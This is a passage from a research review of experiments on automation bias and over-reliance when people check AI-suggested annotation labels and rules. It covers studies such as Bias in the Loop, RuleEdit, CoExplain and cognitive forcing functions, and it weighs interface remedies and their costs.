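The experiment shows that suggestions changed people's labels, but it doesn't show that the labels got worse. Applying the themes takes judgement, and crowdworkers in a preliminary test showed only low to medium agreement on them. The control group's labels therefore can't be treated as correct answers, only as what people chose without suggestions.

Some suggestions probably corrected oversights. Under the community workers' guide, a speaker who avoided the vaccine because of studies about heart problems counts as basing decisions on data. A crowdworker who associates "data" with official statistics could easily miss this. People may also overlook a theme because there are 20 to consider. The assisted group also gave the data theme to four quotes for which GPT-4 had not suggested it, perhaps because some people had learned to apply the theme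 more broadly. With so few quotes, chance is an equally good explanation.

Each person answered two hidden test questions. The overall failure rate was 11.6% and did not differ significantly between groups, so comprehension did not seem to suffer. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed in the preliminary test, so these could identify people who didn't understand the task at all, but not people who accepted a doubtful suggestion on a borderline quote. Participants rated the suggestions 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 2, slightly above "somewhat helpful", even though most of the suggestions were among the majority labels.

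Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts, or people who know the community, might resist suggestions more. The models are also old (this version of GPT-4 dates from 2023). A current model's suggestions would probably be right more often, but its remaining errors might be harder to notice.

Researchers could separate anchoring from learning by including some suggestions they know are wrong. People who have learned what a theme means should reject those and keep the good ones. Researchers could also record each person's answer before showing the suggestion, then count how often people switch to right and wrong answers. Or they could remove the suggestions after a while. People who learned from the suggestions should then label new quotes better than a group that never had them.

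The existing data also allow a partial test, because GPT-4 and Llama made different suggestions for the same New York quotes. If people followed whichever suggestion they saw when the models' suggestions differed, the suggestions rather than the quotes would explain much of the change.

### Suggestions known to be wrong

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,784 people. Participants looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas figure, presented as "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors among them. The task used tables instead of running text, but each answer was objectively right or wrong.

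How many errors people caught depended greatly on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Caught | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 18% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% | about 23% |
| Figure that breaks the definition of what to report | 31% | 69% |

People could find the first two kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. To find the third, they had to understand and apply the reporting rules, which were on the screen. Lack of understanding also caused under-reliance. One suggestion was right for a technical reason that few participants knew, and only 21% handled it correctly.

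Every participant in the experiment saw suggestions, so its results don't distinguish the influence of the AI from the difficulty of the task. But Chen and colleagues' experiment had an unaided group, and it showed that wrong machine labels cause extra mistakes. Together, the two experiments make it hard to attribute all of the change in Schroeder and colleagues' study to learning.

Beck and colleagues also varied the effort needed to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. In a labelling tool, a reject button that opens an extra form may have the same effect.

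People who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did showing three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment in its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, and adds that this bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

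### Experts and newer models

The best evidence that suggestions can help trained people comes from clinical research. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 17 research staff who read notes about cancer patients and graded six possible side effects of immunotherapy. Each person labelled some notes alone and others with help from a system based on GPT-4.1-mini, which suggested labels and highlighted the evidence in the note. The researchers randomised the order and compared the results with a separately prepared answer key.

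| Measure | Alone | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 s | 242 s |
| Notes with all six current grades correct | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Individual current grades correct | 76% | 81% |
| Agreement on current grades, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades, second set | 0.51 | 0.82 |

(The agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

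The time saving of over 40% is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Help raised the odds of getting all six grades right by 45% (95% confidence interval 1% to 108%), but the five-point gain on individual grades was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved more clearly, from 86% to 93%, on whether the doctor had attributed the problem to the cancer drug.

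Agreement rose far more than accuracy. With suggestions, the staff gave nearly the same grades, but almost one in five was still wrong. A hospital that measured only agreement would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Gallifant and colleagues think people probably anchored on the suggestions, and say their study cannot distinguish useful consistency from complacency. They recommend testing whether people still detect the model's errors.

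Trained annotators do not always accept a machine's suggestions. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) had five people correct suggested labels for FrameNet, a database that describes the situation a word evokes, such as buying or selling. They accepted 6.6% of the suggestions unchanged, edited 65% and deleted 20%. They used an average of 81 different labels per document, compared with 68 when working from scratch. This is the opposite of the narrowing that Schroeder and colleagues warned about.

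The program that suggested the labels supplied only 34% of the required details, so people had little reason to trust it. Even after all the editing, the final labels were slightly closer to the program's output than to the labels people had made without help (0.78 against 0.75 on a scale up to 1). The average time per sentence fell only from 15 to 13 minutes, and work was slower on seven of the twelve documents. All five annotators were among the paper's authors, so they knew the purpose of the study. A similar 2009 experiment, which Belcavello and colleagues summarise, included deliberately inserted errors and found that pre-filled labels did not change the kinds of mistakes people made.

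In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring among doctors. Two pathologists corrected a language model's drafts for cancer reports, and also labelled 196 of the reports without a draft. Agreement with and without drafts differed by only 0.015 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the doctors. That is plausible for facts such as a tumour's grade, which a pathologist can look up in the report. But comparing agreement is a weak test, because people can agree equally often with and without a draft but on different labels.

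In *IndoHotelABSA*, Sika, Sediyono and colleagues (2026) asked three people to correct labels that Google's Gemini models had suggested for Indonesian hotel reviews. The labels recorded which of seven subjects, such as cleanliness or price, a review mentioned, and whether the comment was positive, negative or neutral. Three weeks later, the same people labelled 100 of the reviews again from an empty form. Their agreement rose from 0.91 to 0.98, so by the test that Chow and colleagues used, the suggested labels had not inflated agreement.

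19% of the labels differed from the earlier ones. People working without a draft found 378 mentions of the seven subjects, about a quarter more than the 303 in the corrected labels. Most of the additional mentions were complaints. When Gemini overlooked a complaint about the breakfast, for example, a person checking its draft might confirm the labels already there and miss the omission.

Suggestions led the crowdworkers in New York to add themes, while drafts apparently led the hotel annotators to leave some out. Both groups stayed close to what they were shown. The hotel study had only three annotators, who may have become more thorough with practice, but it shows why reviewers need to look for missing labels as well as wrong ones.

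### Does it help to say that a suggestion comes from AI?

In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. People who were told took 79 seconds per quote, compared with 78 for those who weren't, and both groups rated the suggestions about equally helpful. The overlap between majority labels and suggestions was above 80% in both groups. Some people who weren't told may have guessed the source.

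Studies of other tasks found modest effects, not all of which are reasons for caution. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (2026), people estimated teams' chances of winning Olympic matches after seeing a deliberately high or low figure. Their estimates moved slightly more towards the figure when it was labelled as coming from AI than when it was labelled as coming from an expert. In *Human or machine?* (2026), people correcting translations labelled as AI output concentrated more on errors of meaning and logic, and less on whether the text sounded natural.

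People have good reasons to want to know where a suggestion comes from, but these results do not support treating the notice about its source as a safeguard. Knowing the source does not show a reviewer which of ten suggestions is wrong.

### Judging first and seeing the suggestion second

A labelling tool can keep people's judgements independent by hiding the suggestion until they have answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, took this approach because of findings such as Schroeder and colleagues'. The model was still useful as a second reader, as its suggestions included cues that annotators had missed. For example, the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker.

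*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a system that hides the models' labels from experts. It uses disagreements between several models to choose which texts the experts read, and shuffles the texts so that their order gives no hint of the expected label. The experts write down a label and a reason, which a language model then uses to revise the labelling instructions.

Langner and colleagues also had their two annotators label texts without seeing the model's answers, which took about 50% longer. Agreement fell only slightly, so the team went back to visible labels. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people tested a tool for labelling opinions in reviews, and visible suggestions cut the average time per text from 35 to 24 seconds, a saving that is hard to give up when there are 10,000 texts to label.

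A team can compromise by having people review suggested labels for the training data but label a random sample from scratch for testing. Mistakes in the training labels still matter, but the team can measure their effect. *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* (2026) made a similar change when evaluating a model that outlines parts of the skull in scans. It stopped treating expert-corrected outlines as an independent answer key and had two experts draw new ones without seeing the model's outlines.

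A random sample of 100 texts can reveal a large problem. If a model labels 80 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%. Rare categories need larger samples, because a theme that occurs in 2% of texts, as "basing decisions on data" did in the control group, would appear only about twice in 100.

### From labels to rules

None of these experiments asked people to approve labelling rules, and their results may not apply to that task. A person reviewing a label can see the whole text, whereas reviewing a rule involves judging texts that are mostly not on the screen. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most errors that were visible in the table but missed most that required applying a definition. If reviewing a rule is more like applying a definition, people could over-rely on suggested rules more than on suggested labels.

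People could also review suggested rules better than suggested labels. A project may have 100 rules but 10,000 texts, so a reviewer can spend several minutes on each rule. A tool can also run a rule on texts that people have labelled independently and show how often the rule is right, as HEIDL did with its training sentences. A tool cannot check a single label on a new text this way.

A bad rule that passes review does far more harm than a bad label. Rules also tend to have only one reviewer, while the New York quotes had five.

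Reviewed labels can also make tests of a rule less reliable, because reviewers may leave many of the model's mistakes in place and RuleChef cannot detect mistakes that its rules share with the labels. For example, if a model wrongly labels messages as spam because they contain links, and reviewers don't correct those labels, the rule "contains 'http'" will look more precise than it is.

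## RuleEdit and Editable XAI: helping people find and correct bad rules

People in the annotation experiments left many wrong suggestions in place, although they were free to reject them. Two systems from 2026 are meant to make errors easier to notice and rules easier to repair. RuleEdit helps therapists assess the movements of people recovering from a stroke, and Editable XAI (short for "explainable AI") works with tables of figures on incomes, house prices and heart disease. Neither classifies text, but they are relevant here because their developers studied what people do when they can check a model against rules or rewrite the rules.

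### How RuleEdit points out a doubtful prediction

In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo used videos of people raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. A neural network scores each movement 0, 1 or 2 for its range, and again for compensation, which means using other parts of the body to make up for a weak arm, for example by leaning forward. Simple rules also score the movement, each by comparing one measurement, such as the distance between wrist and head, with two thresholds.

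If the network gives a high score for range but the wrist stops well short of the head, the rule gives a lower score, and the screen highlights the contradiction. The equivalent for text would be a warning when a classifier labels a comment harmless but the rule "contains 'http'" labels it spam.

Disagreement between the network and the rules was a better sign of a wrong prediction than the network's uncertainty. Lee and Teo compared several warning signs by how well they picked out wrong predictions, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Disagreement with the rules scored 0.64, disagreement among three separately trained copies of the network scored 0.52, and measures of the network's uncertainty scored 0.46 to 0.49.

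### What people did with the warnings

In a within-subjects experiment, nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 novices, mostly nurses and students, each used both versions of the system. They first judged 14 videos alone. They then made 14 decisions with each version, and the network's prediction was correct for ten and wrong for four. Both versions showed the network's prediction, its confidence and the measurements that most influenced the prediction, but only one highlighted contradictions with the rules.

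| | Network's output only | Contradictions highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the prediction | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct afterwards | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong predictions accepted (over-reliance) | 58.4% | 37.9% |
| Right predictions rejected (under-reliance) | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| Decisions changed from right to wrong | 12.7% | 4.7% |

Lee and Teo's headline gain of "14.16%" is in percentage points, from 67.86% to 82.02%, a relative gain of 21%. It compares people who had the network and the warnings with the same people working alone. The warnings themselves added 12.31 points, the difference between the versions with and without them. About two thirds of that came from people keeping correct answers they would otherwise have given up.

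Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, which is unusual, because a reviewer who only becomes more suspicious rejects more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. But each person saw only four wrong predictions per version, so the 20-point fall in over-reliance means each person caught, on average, less than one more wrong prediction. The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant for therapists or novices alone, though both groups were small.

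People may also have improved by siding with the rules in every disagreement, without looking at the video again. This could have worked if the rules were more accurate than the network. The paper's appendix reports an overall performance of 0.91 for the three best rules, while the network's F1 was 0.83 for range and 0.81 for compensation. However, Lee and Teo picked the rules by their performance on held-out data, which may have inflated the 0.91. A third version that showed only the rules would have tested this explanation.

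A text-labelling tool could easily issue similar warnings, since it can run the accepted rules on any text. The warnings would help less if the classifier made the same mistakes as the rules, as it does when it has learned from labels those rules produced.

### Previewing an edit

In the second half of the experiment, people could correct the system by choosing a rule and moving its thresholds. RuleEdit estimated the effect before they applied the change. It leaves the network unchanged and averages the network's probabilities with those of the rules. If the network gives its top-ranked score a probability of 70% and three rules give that score 20%, 30% and 40%, the average is 40%, so a different score may now come first. RuleEdit repeats this for a set of test videos to estimate how much accuracy the edit would gain or lose.

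Everyone saw this estimate. In one version, they also saw a map that placed similar movements close together. It showed the positions of patients, and of the average case for each score, before and after the edit. The experiment therefore compared a plain preview with a richer one, and cannot show whether a preview is better than none.

| Where the edited rules applied | Plain preview | Preview with map |
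|---|---|---|
| The patient for whom the person edited them | +11.5 points | +36.4 points |
| All patients | +2.4 points | −5.1 points |

The richer preview led to edits that helped the individual patient much more but harmed the model when Lee and Teo pooled them. An average gain of 36 points means the model had been right less than about 64% of the time for these patients. People were editing cases where the network had failed or they disagreed with it, so there was plenty to correct. If the preview and the final test used the same videos, some of the gain may also come from fitting the edits to the test, as happened with the film reviews in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

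Most text classifiers fit the second row of the table because one set of rules serves everybody, though a personal spam filter fits the first. A reviewer correcting one wrongly labelled message may fix the rule for that message and break it for others, much as sensible keyword edits disrupted the sorting of the students' email in 2008. A preview for a labelling rule should therefore show an edit's effect on all texts as well as on the one that prompted it.

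### Explanations that people can rewrite

RuleEdit's users adjusted rules that the system supplied. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people write the rules the model uses. They argue that users who disagree with a read-only explanation have no way to correct it. They also expected people to understand rules better after writing them, because research on learning has found that people take in material better when they produce it themselves (the generation effect).

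In a preliminary study, the team gave 14 students a ready-made set of rules for each subject and asked them to build their own. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning, even though the supplied ones were more accurate. But they had trouble choosing thresholds, such as the blood pressure at which the risk of heart disease becomes high. The team's system, CoExplain, therefore leaves the reasoning to the user and helps with the thresholds.

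The rules form a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. CoExplain converts the tree into a neural network that makes the same predictions. Each test becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for yes and one for no, whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For two tests with values p and q that must both hold, the network computes

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

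If both tests clearly hold, the result is 1, and if either clearly fails, the result is 0. If they hold to degrees of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.7. Because of these intermediate values, moving a threshold slightly changes the output slightly, so ordinary training methods can calculate which way to move the threshold.

The user can then ask for either of two kinds of improvement. The cautious kind changes only thresholds, for example from 38 to 40 years, and the user can lock any threshold that should stay put. The bolder kind may also add, remove or rearrange tests. To keep the result close to what the user wrote, CoExplain minimises a sum of three terms:

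prediction errors + a × difference from the user's predictions + b × difference from the user's tree

The last difference is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Two sliders set the weights a and b. With both at zero, CoExplain would optimize only for accuracy, and with very high weights it would hardly change the tree. It shows the revised tree beside the original, and the user can accept all or part of it.

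Similarity is an imperfect measure of what the user intended, because a change that is small in the formula can still remove the test the user cared about most. One participant objected when the system dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from a rule about house prices, and another was confused when it swapped the positions of age and cholesterol.

### Does writing a rule help people understand it?

The main study had 43 participants from a university, aged 19 to 30. One group could only read the model's rules, another edited them without help, and a third edited them with CoExplain's suggestions. Everyone worked on all three subjects and tried to predict the model's answers in 20 cases per subject.

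| | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer predicted, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Model's answer predicted, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model's answer predicted, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the original type of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

(The first three rows are for predictions made with the rules on screen.)

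People who edited the rules were clearly better at predicting the model, but that model ran on their own rules. Before the test, everyone studied guidelines drawn from one part of the data. The read-only group had a harder task because the researchers deliberately trained its model on another part, so that it would conflict with what people had learned. Editors could remove the conflict by changing the model. Their advantage may therefore come from having a model that matched their own thinking, whether or not writing rules deepened their understanding.

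The read-only tree for house prices matched the network's predictions about 97% of the time and had at most four levels, so anyone who traced each house through it would have been right almost every time. The readers were right 62% of the time. Apparently many of them did not follow the rules step by step, and may have relied on their own ideas about what makes a house expensive. A reviewer reading a suggested labelling rule could likewise judge what the rule ought to mean instead of what it matches.

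People can also know exactly what a rule does and still be wrong about whether it should do that. Editors lowered the model's accuracy on the original data by 19 points when they worked alone and by 9 with suggestions. Accuracy fell partly because the guidelines came from different data, and the edited models did better on data that fitted the guidelines. Chen, Bai and colleagues warn that a model can reinforce its user's mistaken reasoning.

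Participants accepted 89.7% of the edits that CoExplain proposed. Nobody measured how many of those edits were bad, but some comments suggest over-reliance. One participant gave up their own structure because "the AI will just give me a better one".

A fairer comparison of writing rules and reading them would pair each writer with a reader who receives the finished rules, then have both predict the same model's outputs. To measure how closely people check the rules, the researchers could insert a few bad thresholds and count how many each person finds.

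### Interfaces that force reflection

Another approach changes how people encounter a suggestion without changing the rules. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapts cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These are measures, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", that interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first plausible answer.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that contained fewer. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. In the three forcing designs, people either made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked for it. The researchers compared these with two ordinary displays, one with an explanation and one that also showed the AI's confidence when it was low.

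When people picked the ingredient to replace, the three forcing designs together reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, and showing the AI's confidence did not differ significantly from leaving it out. For the whole decision, which included finding the best substitute, the fall in over-reliance was too small to be reliable.

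Even with forcing, people identified the right ingredient only 27% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

Buçinca and colleagues do not report under-reliance, but their figures allow an estimate. People picked the right ingredient on 56% of all questions with ordinary displays and 57% with forcing. On the quarter of questions where the suggestion was wrong, they were right 8% of the time with ordinary displays and 27% with forcing. Accuracy on the remaining questions must therefore have been about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75, or 72%, with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing. So people rejected about 28% of right suggestions with ordinary displays and 33% with forcing, and this loss nearly cancelled out the gain from accepting fewer wrong suggestions.

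Accepting a bad labelling rule usually does more harm than rejecting a good one, so forcing could be worthwhile for these rules even if the number of correct decisions stays the same.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list forcing among the measures that helped, along with getting a second opinion, which is roughly what RuleEdit's rules provide. They found no effect from showing uncertainty or from explaining a suggestion with examples. However, 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay participants, and 20 already asked for a first judgement, so most tests of other remedies measured what these added to it. RuleEdit's participants had also judged every video beforehand, and they still accepted 58% of wrong predictions when they had no warnings. (Some of them had made the same mistake unaided.)

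Forcing has also failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This may partly explain RuleEdit's better result, since a highlighted contradiction shows the reviewer where to look.

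*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

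The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if questions. No group that answered questions differed significantly from the group that answered none, either in errors missed or in good drafts rejected. In an analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. People rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, although it did not measurably help them.

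### Arguments against the suggestion

An interface can also present evidence that a suggestion is wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, users saw reasons against the AI's recommendation when their trust in it was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. Using both kinds of explanation within a session reduced inappropriate reliance and improved decisions. Forcing users to pause when their trust was high also helped. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not stop people from rejecting good advice.

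For a labelling rule, the natural counterargument is a text that the rule gets wrong, such as an honest comment with a link to song lyrics. HEIDL showed its experts up to four such sentences per rule, but the study did not test their effect. Finding counterexamples also requires labelled texts, or at least a good guess about which matches are wrong. The timing in *Adjust for Trust* would be harder to copy, because a tool would have to track how much its user trusts it at each moment.

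### Asking about fewer cases

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI that sometimes withholds advice. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and received no advice on two decisions, which the researchers had chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, which served as the test.

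Among the 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance of advice rose from 38% to 53% with the selective AI. Among the others, it fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. The confident group also seems to have found the selective AI less mentally demanding. All of the advice was sound, so the experiment cannot show whether these people became better at judging advice or merely more willing to take it, in which case they would also accept more bad rules.

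The comparison with rule review is also loose because people decided for themselves when the AI gave no advice, whereas a tool that sends only some rules for review has to decide on the rest itself. Suppose that 20 of 100 suggested rules are bad, and that a reviewer who sees all 100 accepts half of the bad ones, so 10 get through. Now suppose the tool sends the reviewer only the 40 most doubtful rules, which include 15 of the bad ones, and accepts the other 60 automatically. Even if the lighter workload reduces over-reliance, so that the reviewer accepts 30% of the bad rules instead of 50%, four or five bad rules pass the review and another five are accepted without review. About as many bad rules get through as before, but the reviewer checks 40 rules instead of 100.

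### What the remedies cost

The experiments used different tasks and different kinds of error, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. A dash marks a result that is missing or not comparable.

| Remedy | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Time | Users' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting contradictions with rules | 58% → 38% | 12% → 5% | – | – |
| Own judgement first, a wait, or advice on request | 64% → 48% | about 28% → 33% | 30 s more per case for the wait | System seemed more complex |
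| Showing the AI's confidence | No clear change | – | – | No clear change |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | No clear change | No clear change | – | No clear change in workload |
| Advice in selected cases only | Not tested | Confident users 62% → 47%, others 27% → 32% | – | Less burden for confident users |

(In the last row, some rejections were harmless, because the person had already chosen an equally good option.)

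People's satisfaction with a remedy is a poor guide to whether it works. In the 2021 experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. With wrong suggestions, forcing clearly improved results on the full decision only for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 suggested rules would add 50 minutes. In that time, a reviewer could read three matching texts for every rule, at about ten seconds per text, the speed at which people labelled product reviews for Boecking and colleagues.
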